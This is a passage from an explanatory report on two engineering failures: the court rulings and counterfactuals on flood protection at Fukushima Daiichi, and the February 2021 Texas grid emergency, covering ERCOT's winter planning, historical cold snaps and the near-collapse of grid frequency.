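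Courts have followed the 2022 judgment in later cases against the state. According to a summary by Japan's Ministry of Justice, a Tokyo High Court decision of January 2024 held that the state was not liable, whether or not the 2002 forecast made a tsunami above the site level foreseeable. It also held that the earthquake of 869 had not made such a tsunami foreseeable. A list posted by MEXT includes this decision among eight high court judgments that became final on 22 January 2026. Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Osaka District Court also cleared the state but ordered TEPCO to pay 103 evacuees about 90 million yen in total. Victims can win against TEPCO without proving negligence because Japanese law makes nuclear operators strictly liable for the damage they cause.

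### Would a seawall have worked?

The Supreme Court's majority compared the tsunami TEPCO had calculated with the one that struck in 2011. In the calculation, water rose above the site level only on the southeast side and was up to about 2.6 metres deep near the main buildings. The 2011 tsunami also came over the east side, directly in front of the reactors, and was up to 5.5 metres deep. A wall designed for the calculated tsunami would probably have protected mainly the southeast side and let water in from the east in 2011.

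Justice Mamoru Miura, who dissented, thought that TEPCO would have had to protect the east side too, because the calculated water level in front of Unit 2 was only 0.7 metres below the ground around the buildings, and nobody could rely on a tsunami simulation to that accuracy. His argument is persuasive, but the wall would still have been too low. Even if TEPCO had added several metres and built up to 13 metres on the east side, the wall would have been lower than the 2011 flood, which reached 14 to 15 metres there. Synolakis and Kânoğlu also point out that water meeting a vertical seawall can rise to more than twice the height of the incoming wave. Walls can also fail structurally. The breakwater at Kamaishi, further north, took more than three decades and nearly $1.5 billion to build, and the 2011 tsunami largely destroyed it.

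A breakwater would have come too late in the case against the executives. TEPCO's staff told management in July 2008 that building one would take four years, so even with approval that day, it would not have been finished until mid-2012, more than a year after the tsunami. In the case against the state, it would probably have been finished in time, because the minister could have issued an order much earlier. Miura put the latest reasonable date for an order at about July 2003, more than seven and a half years before the tsunami.

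Justice Koichi Kusano, who agreed with the majority, examined a different counterfactual. Suppose the earthquake had been only as strong as the forecast expected, and the plant had no new protection. Would there still have been a nuclear accident? He concluded that there probably would not:

- The 1896 earthquake had caused only moderate shaking on land, so a repeat would probably have left the external power lines working.
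- At Unit 1, the calculated flood was generally less than 1 metre deep, and other buildings stood between the unit and the incoming water. Its electrical equipment would probably have survived.
- Unit 2 was somewhat more exposed, but could have drawn power from Unit 1.
- Unit 3's own switching station would have flooded. But because of construction work, the unit was taking its external power through Unit 2 on the day of the earthquake.
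- Unit 4 would probably have lost all power, but its reactor contained no fuel.

The analysis weakens the argument that the 2008 calculation, taken literally, predicted three meltdowns, but it also shows how little protection the plant had. Kusano expected most of the emergency generators to fail even in this smaller flood, and he wrote that he was "filled with horror" at how much his conclusion depended on chance. He accepted that this dependence could be strong evidence that the state had breached its duty.

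### Watertight rooms and higher generators

Miura disagreed with the majority mainly about what TEPCO would have done besides building a wall. A wall takes years to build, and until it was finished the reactors would have been running on a site that might flood. He argued that TEPCO would have had to seal the rooms with the emergency power equipment in the meantime, and keep them sealed afterwards as a second layer of protection. The flood did no significant damage to the outer walls and pillars of the main buildings. Water got in through entrances and other openings, which engineers knew how to seal.

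The exact height of the water matters less for a sealed room than for a wall, but it still matters because the pressure of still water rises in proportion to its depth. At ground level, a door designed for 2.6 metres of water would have faced about 2.1 times its design pressure in a flood 5.5 metres deep. A generous safety factor might have covered the difference. In the worst case for a room at the bottom of an 8-metre basement, the rest of the building fills up, and the water at the floor would be 10.6 metres deep in the calculated flood and 13.5 metres in the real one, an increase of only 27 percent. Miura also noted that the calculated depth beside the shared fuel-storage building, which housed two air-cooled generators, was already close to 5 metres.

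Those two generators are the best reason to think sealing would have worked, because they survived the flood and only their basement switchgear failed. If TEPCO had sealed the right switchgear and battery rooms, all four units could in principle have kept some power through the cables between neighbouring units. Sealing the water-cooled generators' rooms would have helped much less, because those generators also needed the seawater pumps.

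Those pumps also carried away the reactors' heat. Without them, the plant would have had no normal way to remove that heat even with power, as Acton and Hibbs note. But operators with working instruments and valves would have had much more time to lower the pressure and bring in water, as they did at Unit 5.

If the generators had been uphill, the exact flood height would hardly have mattered. Synolakis and Kânoğlu think that generators 6 metres above the site would probably have survived, and put the cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars. That seems low if it has to include protected switchgear and cables. They add that even if the tsunami had torn the cables, workers could have restored power within hours. This would have been soon enough for Units 2 and 3, whose steam-driven pumps ran for a day or more. It might have been too late for Unit 1, where fuel damage began two or three hours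 after the tsunami. Sealed batteries would have helped more there, because they could have powered the control room's gauges and the isolation condenser's controls.

The district court in the shareholders' case found that sealing would have taken about two years, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). TEPCO had two years and seven months between the July 2008 meeting and the tsunami, so on that estimate it had enough time, but not much to spare.

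### Four plants on the same coast

The tsunami hit four nuclear plants along about 230 kilometres of coast. Synolakis and Kânoğlu give most of the figures below. Heights are in metres above each plant's reference level, which differs slightly at Tokai Daini.

| | Onagawa | Fukushima Daiichi | Fukushima Daini | Tokai Daini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design tsunami height | 13.6 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Tsunami height in 2011 | 13 | 13 | 9 | 5.4 |
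| Height of the site | 14.8 (13.8 after the ground sank) | 10 and 13 | 12 | 8 |
| External power lines still working | 1 of 5 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| Emergency generators still working | 6 of 8 | 1 of 13 | 3 of 12 | 2 of 3 |

(For Onagawa, the paper's table shows two damaged generators, while its text says that only two survived. The plant had an external line in either case.)

Onagawa was the closest of the four plants to the earthquake, and it survived largely because of a decision made in the 1960s. In 1968 civil engineers at its owner, Tohoku Electric, interviewed local people and estimated a maximum tsunami height of about 3 metres from the events of 1896 and 1933. This was almost the same as TEPCO's figure for Fukushima Daiichi. But the engineers also considered the older tsunamis of 869 and 1611. They did not know how high the water had risen at Onagawa in those years, so they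 put the plant at 14.8 metres, almost five times their estimate. Later studies raised the estimate to 9.1 metres and then, in 2002, to 13.6 metres, which was still below the site.

Tohoku Electric deserves credit for this, although the comparison is slightly unfair to TEPCO. The Sanriku coast, where Onagawa stands, has a long history of destructive tsunamis, and the JSCE method gave 13.6 metres there but only 5.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi. Onagawa also escaped only narrowly. The earthquake lowered the ground by a metre, which left the site about 0.8 metres above the tsunami, and water still entered a basement through a seawater pump conduit.

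Tokai Daini, about 100 kilometres south of Fukushima Daiichi, shows how much a modest upgrade could achieve. Its owner, Japan Atomic Power Company, had raised the design height from 4.9 to 5.7 metres, using a tsunami source model from Ibaraki Prefecture that resembled the 1677 earthquake. The tsunami reached 5.4 metres, above the old design height but below the new one. Workers had finished a 6.1-metre wall around the seawater pumps two days earlier, but had sealed the pipe openings in only one of the two pump pits. Water entered the unsealed pit and disabled one generator, but the other two kept running. Acton and Hibbs think that without the upgrades the plant would almost certainly have lost all three. Because it had no external power, this might have led to a much more serious accident.

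Fukushima Daini, TEPCO's other plant on this coast, shows why a design should not be judged by its outcome. TEPCO had underestimated the tsunami there as well as at Daiichi. At Daini, the tsunami exceeded the design height by 4 metres and ran up onto ground 3 metres higher than its height at the shore. Nine of the twelve generators failed, but one external power line survived the earthquake, and the plant avoided a meltdown.

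### Negligence and prudence

Hindsight makes the 15.7-metre calculation stand out from the other studies TEPCO had, including some that suggested much less danger. Courts try to correct for this by comparing defendants with the practice of their time. Justice Hiroyuki Kanno, who also agreed with the majority in 2022, compared the case to a fatal accident in a hospital. Investigators may later find that some equipment would have saved the patient, but the hospital was not negligent if other hospitals lacked it too and no standard required it. He considered TEPCO and the state "excessively slow" to check the forecast, but thought that before 2011 experts had hardly discussed sealing rooms against a tsunami as a main protective measure.

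This last point is doubtful. Watertight sealing was not standard practice, but engineers knew about it. The district court found that sealed rooms already existed in parts of Fukushima Daiichi and at other companies' plants. Japan Atomic Power Company was sealing its pump pits at Tokai Daini before the tsunami, and TEPCO's own working group was considering watertight buildings in 2010.

Miura made the more basic objection that if courts measure care by what an industry usually does, companies escape liability when the whole industry neglects a danger. He also doubted that the practice the majority relied on had existed. Before 2002, operators had kept plants dry by building them on high ground, and he found no sign that the government had ever licensed a plant on the basis that a seawall would keep the site dry. In August 2002 TEPCO told the regulator, NISA, that it would deal with the forecast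 through probabilistic studies, and NISA accepted this without examining the question properly. Miura argued that this inaction should not count as evidence that nothing more was necessary.

Criminal courts have another reason for caution. In a commentary on the acquittals, the criminal-law scholar Masahide Maeda (2025) explains that Japanese courts consider both whether a defendant could foresee the harm and whether they had a duty to avoid it, and that the value of the activity affects the result. He thought the decision was to be expected from earlier case law. A court needs stronger evidence to find that executives had to shut down a power station than to find that they should have sealed some doors.

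An engineer deciding in 2008 needed to compare the cost of a precaution with the risk of waiting, not prove that a particular measure would stop a particular tsunami. If the forecast was right, and an 1896-type earthquake struck the stretch of trench off Fukushima about once every 530 years, the chance of one during a four-year wait was about 0.75 percent. Miura cites an IAEA objective that severe core damage at existing reactors should happen no more than about once in 10,000 reactor-years, or 0.04 percent per reactor over the same four years. Even an engineer who gave the forecast only a one in four chance of being right would have put the chance of such an earthquake at about 0.2 percent, five times the objective.

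Kusano was right that a flood on the site would not necessarily have melted any fuel, but Kusano's reasons included the coincidences at Units 3 and 4, which nobody could have counted on in 2008.

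## What cold was the Texas grid prepared for, and had worse happened before?

In 2021 the Texas grid had several separate limits for cold weather, rather than a single design value like the height of a nuclear plant's design tsunami. ERCOT, the grid operator, forecast the highest demand of the coming winter and assumed a level of outages among the generating units. Each unit also had its own ambient design temperature, which its owner did not necessarily know. No rule required the demand forecast, the outage assumption and the design temperatures to be based on the same weather.

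### An almost isolated grid

ERCOT manages about 90 percent of the electricity use in Texas. It schedules more than 700 generating units, runs the market in which their owners sell power, and balances supply and demand from moment to moment. It owns no power stations or lines.

Most grid operators in the United States can draw heavily on their neighbours in an emergency, because they share a large network of alternating-current lines. ERCOT runs a separate network with only four links to the eastern US network and Mexico, and operators have to schedule the power that crosses them. The main official account of the emergency is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which develops reliability standards for the grid. It reports that ERCOT could import at most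 1,220 MW over all four links at once, less than 2 percent of the demand ERCOT considered extreme. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, imported nearly 13,000 MW from the east at the peak on 15 February 2021.

### The assessment for winter 2020/21

On 5 November 2020, ERCOT (2020) published its assessment for the coming winter. It added up the capacity it expected to have at the hour of highest demand, then subtracted that demand and the capacity likely to be out of service.

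The resources came to 82,513 MW. ERCOT counted coal, gas and nuclear units at their full winter ratings, but wind farms at only part of their capacity: 43 percent on the coast, 32 percent in the Panhandle and 19 percent elsewhere. It also counted 838 MW of imports, the average during emergencies in the winter of 2013/14.

ERCOT made two forecasts of peak winter demand. The normal forecast, 57,699 MW, assumed average weather for a winter peak, based on the years 2004 to 2018. The extreme forecast, 67,208 MW, was based on the winter of 2011, when a cold snap caused blackouts. FERC and NERC treat the extreme forecast as having a 10 percent chance of being exceeded in a given winter. It was only 2 percent above the 65,915 MW that Texans had used on the morning of 17 January 2018.

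ERCOT based its outage estimates on weekday mornings in the previous three winters, when an average of 4,074 MW was out for maintenance and 4,542 MW because of breakdowns. For its extreme case, ERCOT raised the breakdown figure to a level exceeded in about one in twenty of those morning hours and added the capacity that north Texas units had lost to fuel shortages on 17 January 2018. Including maintenance, the extreme case assumed 13,953 MW of outages.

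| Scenario (all figures in MW) | Resources | Demand | Outages | Loss from low wind | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal demand, typical outages | 82,513 | 57,699 | 8,616 | 0 | 16,198 |
| Normal demand, typical outages, low wind | 82,513 | 57,699 | 8,616 | 5,279 | 10,919 |
| Extreme demand, typical outages | 82,513 | 67,208 | 9,413 | 0 | 5,892 |
| Extreme demand, extreme outages | 82,513 | 67,208 | 13,953 | 0 | 1,352 |
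| Extreme demand, extreme outages, low wind (not in the assessment) | 82,513 | 67,208 | 13,953 | 5,279 | −3,927 |

The worst scenario ERCOT published left 1,352 MW in reserve, below the 2,300 MW threshold under which it risked having to declare an emergency. That reserve was slightly less than the capacity of one reactor at the South Texas nuclear plant, which ERCOT listed at 1,353 MW.

The public message was more cheerful. ERCOT's manager of resource adequacy, Pete Warnken, said that staff had studied both normal and extreme conditions and believed there was enough generation. NERC's *Winter Reliability Assessment* (2020) reported that ERCOT anticipated "no reliability issues", with a reserve margin of 49.8 percent against a target of 13.75 percent. The margin is the spare capacity as a share of demand:

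(82,284 − 54,935) / 54,935 = 49.8%

The 54,935 MW is the normal demand forecast minus the demand that customers had agreed to give up when asked, and the calculation does not subtract ordinary outages from supply. The grid could therefore have a very comfortable margin on paper and still run short in severe cold. NERC did acknowledge that extreme demand and extreme outages together might require emergency measures, but only in its page's summary of the risk scenario.

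### The combination that ERCOT left out

ERCOT considered low wind only with normal demand. FERC and NERC point out that adding low wind to the most extreme scenario would have produced a deficit of 3,927 MW. Readers could easily have missed this gap in NERC's own summary, which listed low wind, extreme demand and extra outages in one sentence about the scenarios in which ERCOT expected to have enough resources.

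These conditions are not independent, because cold can increase heating demand, stop power stations, cut off their gas and put ice on wind turbines, all on the same night. That makes it a common cause, like the tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi. The low-wind figure came from the winter hours when demand minus wind output had been highest, which are the hours when a shortage is most likely. A planner could defend the omission by arguing that a combination of bad assumptions soon becomes too unlikely to plan for, but that argument is weaker when one cause can produce them all. ERCOT also stated that its scenarios were not meant to indicate likelihoods.

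A grid operator could publish a scenario that ended in a shortfall, as MISO did. It combined high demand with its worst recent generator outages and projected a deficit of 5,591 MW across its whole territory, although it still thought it would probably have adequate resources.

ERCOT's estimate of breakdowns had a similar weakness. It based its extreme-demand figure on 2011 but its extreme-outage figure on three later winters, mostly on ordinary mornings. The only explicit allowance for severe cold was the fuel shortages of January 2018. According to FERC and NERC, the 2011 cold snap, which also affected other south-western states, had put as much as 14,702 MW out of service. ERCOT may have had reason to discount that figure, because owners had improved some plants since then. But it still needed an estimate of how many units would fail in cold at least as severe as in 2011, and a high percentile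 of outages on ordinary winter mornings does not provide one.

### Which assumption failed by more?

Texans used 69,871 MW on the evening of 14 February 2021, a winter record, before ERCOT began disconnecting customers. ERCOT later estimated that demand would have reached 76,819 MW the next day if no one had lost power. From the morning of 15 February to the early afternoon of 17 February, an average of about 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable.

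| | Extreme assumption | February 2021 | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 67,208 MW | 76,819 MW | 9,611 MW (14%) |
| Outages | 13,953 MW | about 34,000 MW | about 20,000 MW (144%) |
| Outages, with low wind added to the assumption | 19,232 MW | about 34,000 MW | about 14,800 MW (77%) |

Outages exceeded ERCOT's assumption by more than demand did, but the two outage figures cover different things. ERCOT's 13,953 MW covers only maintenance and breakdowns at thermal and hydroelectric units, because ERCOT had already counted wind and solar farms at reduced output when adding up its resources. The 34,000 MW includes wind and solar farms, measured against what they could have produced in the weather at the time. The last row of the table roughly corrects for this by adding the whole low-wind allowance to ERCOT's assumption. This correction favors ERCOT, because the later figure does not count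 low wind as an outage, but the excess is still much larger than the excess for demand. The 34,000 MW is also an average over more than two days, while ERCOT's assumption was for a single peak hour.

ERCOT's extreme scenario underestimated both demand and outages, and either error alone would have left the grid short. With the actual demand of February 2021 and only the outages in the scenario, the deficit would have been 8,259 MW, of which customers who had agreed to cut their use could have covered about 2,800 MW. With the extreme demand forecast and the actual outages, the deficit would have been nearly 19,000 MW. A planner who corrected only the demand forecast would therefore have predicted less than half of the actual shortfall.

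ERCOT's neighbours underestimated demand too, but by less. FERC and NERC compare each operator's extreme forecast with the peak that demand would have reached without power cuts. That peak exceeded the forecast by 14.3 percent in ERCOT, 5.7 percent in the Southwest Power Pool to the north, and 4.8 percent in MISO's southern region. The Southwest Power Pool's extreme forecast was its normal forecast plus 5 percent, so its smaller error is not evidence of a better method.

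### No common design temperature

ERCOT based its outage figures on past breakdowns, not on the temperature at which each unit would stop working, which depended on how its owner had built and maintained it. Most power stations in the northern United States have their boilers and turbines indoors, where the heat they give off helps keep pipes from freezing. Many southern owners leave this equipment outdoors so that it does not overheat in summer. In winter they rely on insulation, windbreaks, heaters and heat tracing (electric cables that warm the pipes).

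Texas set no minimum temperature that every generating unit had to withstand, and owners did not have to allow for wind, which cools exposed pipes faster. FERC and NERC found that many owners did not know the design temperature of their plants. Twenty-six units in ERCOT's area, totaling 3,675 MW, had no winter preparation plan. Many units failed in February 2021 even though the weather was milder than they were designed to withstand.

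This made it impossible to locate the grid's cliff edge. An engineer at Fukushima Daiichi could compare a wave height with the height of the ground. To make the equivalent comparison in Texas, ERCOT would have needed to know how many units were likely to stop at −5 °C, at −10 °C and so on, and how much gas the wells would deliver at each temperature, but it had neither set of figures.

### Had Texas been this cold before?

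Less than two weeks after the blackouts, four researchers submitted *How unprecedented was the February 2021 Texas cold snap?* (Doss-Gollin, Farnham and colleagues, 2021), a study of whether there had been any warning in earlier weather records. They mainly used hourly temperatures since 1950 on a grid with cells about 25 kilometres across. These come from a reanalysis, which combines weather observations with a computer model. They checked the results against a second gridded record and against Texas weather stations with at least 60 years of data.

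Temperature records alone are not enough, because a grid operator cares less about a frozen ranch than about a frozen city. The researchers therefore estimated the need for heating:

1. For each hour and place, take the number of degrees by which the temperature is below 65 °F (about 18 °C). At −10 °C the result is about 28 Celsius degrees, and at 20 °C it is zero.
2. Average the results over ERCOT's area, giving each place a weight according to its population in 2020.
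3. Average again over periods from one hour to four days, and keep the highest value of each winter.
4. Fit a generalized extreme value distribution to these yearly maxima and read off the return periods.

The researchers used the 2020 population for every year to show how much heating today's Texans would need if an old cold snap came back. They also left the winter of 2021 out of the fit, so a planner could have calculated the same return periods before the freeze. Including the freeze would have made it look less rare, as with the invented harbour's storm.

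| Cold snap | Need for heating per person, compared with February 2021 | Rotating blackouts on the Texas grid |
|---|---|---|
| February 1951 | Nearly as high over six hours | not given |
| December 1983 | Nearly as high over two days | not given |
| December 1989 | Clearly higher over six hours, about equal over two days | Less than 3 hours |
| February 2011 | Much lower | 7 hours 24 minutes |
| February 2021 | – | More than 70 hours |

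The researchers also mapped the return period of the cold itself at each place. It was below 50 years across nearly all of ERCOT's area, but longer in a band from south-central to south-east Texas, where it was over 100 years in some places. That band contains a substantial share of the state's population and gas-fired generation, so "most of the region" describes the land better than the people or the power stations.

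For the grid as a whole, the comparison with 1989 is more useful than the map because it needs no extrapolation. Texas had similar or worse cold 31 years earlier, within the working lives of many of its power stations. The return periods are less certain, because the researchers warn that they depend on how they are estimated, and the fit assumes that the climate did not change between 1950 and 2020.

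Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, gave a longer return period, telling S&P Global (2021) that the 2011 storm was a one-in-10-year event and the 2021 storm a one-in-75-year event. Even at that rate, a power station running for thirty years would have about a one-in-three chance of being hit by a storm like the one in 2021. Dessler called it a "huge mistake" not to have modelled such a storm, and criticised ERCOT for using only fifteen years of data.

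A window that starts in 2004 leaves out both 1983 and 1989. One can argue for a short window because old demand figures describe a smaller state with different buildings, and warming should make severe cold less frequent in most places. But Doss-Gollin and colleagues show that planners can keep old weather data even if they discard old demand data. ERCOT could have applied the temperatures of 1989 to the population of 2020.

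### How 2021 differed from 1989

The strongest evidence that 2021 was unusual is how long the cold lasted and what came with it. Doss-Gollin and colleagues compared periods of up to four days, so their comparison could miss a local record for duration. FERC and NERC report that some people without power endured more than six days below freezing. Longer cold spells are harder on a grid because cold gradually gets through insulation and houses lose the heat stored in their walls.

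Long cold spells also had precedents, at least on the coast. FERC and NERC describe the winter of 1989 as still the coldest on record around Houston and Galveston, with 14 days below freezing over two to three weeks and lower temperatures than in 2021. The cold of 1983 arrived in seven separate fronts. Freezing rain and snow are more likely than duration to be what set 2021 apart from 1989, since FERC and NERC list 1983, 2011 and 2018, but not 1989, as the earlier events with significant freezing precipitation. Doss-Gollin and colleagues did not include freezing precipitation in their measure.

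The same cold can also produce more demand for electricity than it once did. The measure of heating need is the same for a house with a gas furnace and a house with electric heating, but only the second draws most of its heating energy from the grid. By 2021 about 55 percent of the state's homes and commercial space had electric heating. Many of these buildings use heat pumps, which deliver less heat for each unit of electricity as the air gets colder, or electric resistance heaters, which use more electricity to begin with. As electric heating spreads, each further degree of cold adds more to demand.

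ERCOT had long planned mainly for summer, when air conditioning drove demand to its highest levels. Its previous record was about 74,800 MW, in August 2019. Estimated peak demand for February 2021 was 2,000 MW higher, in a season when owners often take generating units out of service for maintenance.

This weakens the claim that a planner could have predicted the demand of 2021 directly from the weather of 1989, but not the claim that the weather was foreseeable. If anything, a grid that is becoming more sensitive to cold needs a more severe winter scenario, and ERCOT based its scenario on a storm that Doss-Gollin and colleagues call "quite modest".

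### The warnings of 1989 and 2011

The freeze of 21 to 23 December 1989 nearly brought down the whole Texas grid, according to a November 1990 report by the state's utility regulator, the Public Utility Commission of Texas. Texas Vox (2011), the blog of the advocacy group Public Citizen Texas, quotes the report at length. Demand had risen while equipment failures were shutting down generating units. The most common technical faults were broken or inadequate heat tracing and poor insulation on sensing lines, the thin tubes that connect instruments to the equipment they monitor.

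The utilities had started repairs, but the commission wrote that "only direct experience with another deep freeze" would show whether these were enough. According to Texas Vox, nothing ensured that anyone followed the commission's suggestions, and by 2011 the commission had only one copy of the report left, in its library. Texas Vox was campaigning for regulation, but the quoted passages support its main point that engineers had identified the weak equipment two decades earlier.

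In February 2011 much the same equipment froze again. FERC, NERC and the regional reliability body published a joint report that August with 26 recommendations for the electricity industry. FERC and NERC later picked out those that could have helped prevent the 2021 emergency:

- Owners should inspect and maintain heat tracing and insulation, put up adequate windbreaks, and train staff for winter every year.
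- They should work out the design temperatures of their existing units.
- They should consider designing new plants, and changes to old ones, for the lowest temperature ever recorded in the nearest city, with an allowance for wind. Plants that ran only for summer peaks would be exempt.
- Before severe weather, grid operators should get realistic forecasts of each unit's output, taking account of its temperature limit and possible gas shortages.
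- The companies that would carry out load shed should review which gas production and pipeline facilities needed power.

The third recommendation amounts to the oldest kind of design basis, the worst event on record. In Houston it would have meant designing for colder weather than the city had in 2021. The last two recommendations deal with the gas supply, which the owner of a power station could not fix alone.

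### Why winter protection stayed voluntary

Neither report required plants to withstand a particular temperature. The Public Utility Commission oversaw much of the electricity market, but Texas Vox pointed out in 2011 that the commission's duties did not include requiring utilities to protect their plants against winter. That year, state senator Glenn Hegar introduced a bill to make generating companies write public winter plans, which the commission would review regularly. NERC's advice on winter readiness was a voluntary guideline, not one of its mandatory standards.

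ERCOT and the regional reliability body then relied on encouraging owners to prepare for winter. From the winter of 2011/12, they visited 75 to 80 generating units a year, especially those that had frozen before, and held a workshop each autumn. ERCOT also required owners to declare every year that they had completed, or would complete, the preparations in their own winter plans. For the winter of 2020/21, 147 of the 153 companies that FERC and NERC surveyed had sent in a declaration. But seven companies still had work to finish at 18 gas-fired units, including heat tracing repairs, and some of it was not due to be done until 23 December. Remote checks had also replaced the site visits because of the pandemic.

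A more basic weakness of the declarations was that an owner could faithfully follow a poor plan. The visiting staff struggled to tell whether a plan was good unless the unit had already frozen. Owners had little reason to rewrite plans that had not yet failed, and only 27 percent of owners in ERCOT's area had changed theirs in the previous three years.

The system seemed to be working. ERCOT had recorded smaller losses from frozen instruments in cold spells after 2011, and in January 2018 the grid met record winter demand without shedding load. These improvements were real, but the evidence for them came from cold much milder than in 1989.

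Owners also had a commercial reason to delay protecting their plants against cold. ERCOT's market pays them for the electricity they sell but, unlike some other American markets, has no capacity market to pay them for being available. They recover money spent on protection against a rare freeze only if prices are very high when it arrives, while most of the cost of a blackout falls on customers. In S&P Global Platts' *ERCOT expects sufficient resources for the coming winter and spring* (2020), an analyst expected little upward pressure on prices because of the "very substantial reserve margins". Power for delivery in February was trading in the low $30s per megawatt-hour. The large reserve margin reassured the public, but it also meant that owners could expect to earn very little from an extra unit able to run in deep cold.

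In July 2019, after another cold snap caused widespread outages across the south-central states, FERC, NERC and the regional bodies recommended considering a mandatory standard for winter preparation. They also advised planners to model more extreme scenarios, leaving out units known to fail in cold weather. Neither idea had become a requirement by February 2021.

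## How did the cold bring the Texas grid close to collapse?

The Texas grid came closest to collapse shortly before 02:00 on 15 February 2021, when power stations were failing faster than the grid's operator, ERCOT, could reduce demand. ERCOT's staff regained control with about four and a half minutes to spare, but the power cuts they ordered lasted almost three days. Most of the generator outages caused by freezing happened at temperatures that the owners had said their generators could withstand.

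ERCOT expected the cold and issued its first notice on 8 February. Freezing wells had begun to reduce the gas supply the day before. Ice started to stop wind turbines on 10 February, and some gas-fired power stations ran short of fuel from 11 February. At the start of 14 February, nearly 25,000 MW of ERCOT's generating capacity, about a fifth of the total, was out of service, but the rest could still meet demand.

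### Why operators watch the frequency

The generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step, and in Texas they should produce 60 cycles of current a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). The grid stores very little energy, so when customers draw more power than the turbines put in, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning generators. They slow down, and the frequency falls everywhere on the grid. When supply exceeds demand, they speed up. Operators can therefore see from a falling frequency, within seconds, that supply is too low, even if they don't yet know which unit has failed.

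ERCOT normally keeps the frequency between 59.95 and 60.05 Hz. Its first defence against a sudden drop is 2,300 MW of fast reserves, enough to cover the loss of its two largest units. Some of this comes from running units with spare capacity, and up to 60 percent can come from large customers whose equipment disconnects automatically at 59.7 Hz. If the frequency falls to 59.3 Hz, automatic switches called relays disconnect ordinary customers, beginning with 5 percent of demand.

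Power stations have their own relays, because running too slowly can damage a turbine. In Texas, many of these relays would disconnect a unit after the frequency had stayed below 59.4 Hz for nine minutes. This gave the grid a cliff edge, at which a large part of the remaining supply would disconnect at once.

### The night of 14 to 15 February

Demand reached its winter record at 20:00 on 14 February and then eased. At 21:58 ERCOT cancelled its warning of a shortage. Almost immediately the failures accelerated, mainly because of freezing, and ERCOT lost about 6,000 MW more over the next three hours. FERC and NERC reconstructed what followed from ERCOT's records:

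| Time | Frequency | Event | Total load shed ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:15 | 59.958 Hz | With reserves below 2,300 MW, ERCOT declares an emergency and calls on customers who have agreed to cut their use | 0 |
| 01:07 | 59.87 Hz | ERCOT declares the second stage of emergency | 0 |
| 01:20 | 59.944 Hz | ERCOT declares the third stage and orders the first load shed | 1,000 MW |
| 01:26 | 60.001 Hz | Frequency briefly recovers | 1,000 MW |
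| 01:45 | 59.820 Hz | More units fail | 2,000 MW |
| 01:50 | 59.496 Hz | ERCOT orders a larger cut | 5,000 MW |
| 01:51 | Below 59.4 Hz | The nine-minute timers start | 5,000 MW |
| 01:54 | 59.304 Hz | Lowest point | 5,000 MW |
| 01:55 | 59.401 Hz | Frequency rises above the limit after 4 minutes 23 seconds | 8,500 MW |
| 02:00 | Rising | ERCOT orders another cut | 10,500 MW |
| 02:02 | Above 60 Hz | Frequency returns to normal | 10,500 MW |

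By 01:18 the grid had so little spare capacity that the loss of one 133 MW unit, about 0.2 percent of supply, lowered the frequency by 0.031 Hz. Between 01:35 and 01:49, the grid lost more than 3,200 MW as units failed or cut their output. ERCOT may have had less in reserve than its screens showed, because it later found that some companies had been slow to update their figures.

Load shedding takes time because ERCOT gives the order but local utilities disconnect the customers. At 01:54, four minutes after ERCOT had ordered a cut of 3,000 MW, demand had hardly changed. The frequency was then only 0.004 Hz above the level at which relays begin to disconnect customers automatically, and a few relays acted anyway, cutting off 276 MW.

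If the frequency had stayed below 59.4 Hz for the full nine minutes, about 17,000 MW more generation would have disconnected, over a quarter of what was still running. ERCOT's rules reserved at least a quarter of demand for automatic disconnection, or about 15,000 MW at that hour. Even if every relay had worked, cutting that demand might not have made up for the lost generation. FERC and NERC say the result could have been a complete blackout.

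Low or rapidly changing frequency also upset the controls at some power stations, causing 13 outages that totalled almost 4,000 MW. One happened during the recovery, as the frequency shot up at 01:55. A 933 MW coal unit began closing its turbine valves, pressure built up in the boiler, and the unit shut itself down.

By 02:30 the grid was stable enough for ERCOT to restore 1,500 MW. But more units failed during the day, and by 19:00 the load shed had reached 20,000 MW. ERCOT lifted its last load-shed order at 00:42 on 18 February. More than 4.5 million people lost power.

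Utilities normally rotate such cuts so that each neighbourhood loses power only briefly. But they had to spare circuits serving hospitals and police stations, as well as those reserved for automatic disconnection, and cutting 20,000 MW left too few other circuits to rotate. Some utilities had to cut the reserved circuits too, which weakened the protection against another fall in frequency.

The Southwest Power Pool, which could import power from the east, had to shed load for only a little over four hours in total. Stronger links to other grids would also have helped Texas, but FERC and NERC point out that sending ERCOT more power would probably have left less for its neighbours, which were short themselves.

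### Restarting a dead grid

Most large power stations need electricity to start because they must run equipment such as pumps and fans. After a complete blackout, operators begin with black-start units, which can start without the grid. Each one sends power along an isolated line to a larger unit, and operators gradually add more units and customers. ERCOT could not rely on its neighbours for starting power because it had no alternating-current links to them.

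In February 2021 ERCOT had 28 black-start units, including alternates. At 01:45 on 15 February, as the frequency was falling, four of them were out of service and two could run only at reduced output. This removed 14 percent of black-start capacity, which would have slowed a restart but not ruled it out. But 23 of the 28 units had an outage, lost output or failed to start at some point during the cold spell, when operators would have been trying to rebuild the grid had it collapsed.

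All 28 units used gas as their main fuel, though some could also burn oil. A complete blackout would have cut power to many of the wells and processing plants that supplied the gas. FERC and NERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023) confirms that ERCOT had used simulations to check that it had enough black-start units, but warns that gas might be completely unavailable during a restart.

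According to a news article that Heins reposted in *Texas power grid too reliant on natural gas*, the grid could have been down for weeks. The condition of the black-start units makes this plausible, but it is a rough estimate. The length of the outage would have depended heavily on how quickly gas production could recover without power from the grid.

### What froze

Many units failed because small parts froze. A typical sensing line holds water that transmits pressure from a boiler or pipe to an instrument. If the water freezes, the instrument sends a false reading, and the control system may shut down a unit that is otherwise working. One Texas coal unit stopped while producing 577 MW because a frozen sensing line gave a false reading of too much water in its steam drum. Frozen valves and drain lines kept a 749 MW gas-fired unit from starting.

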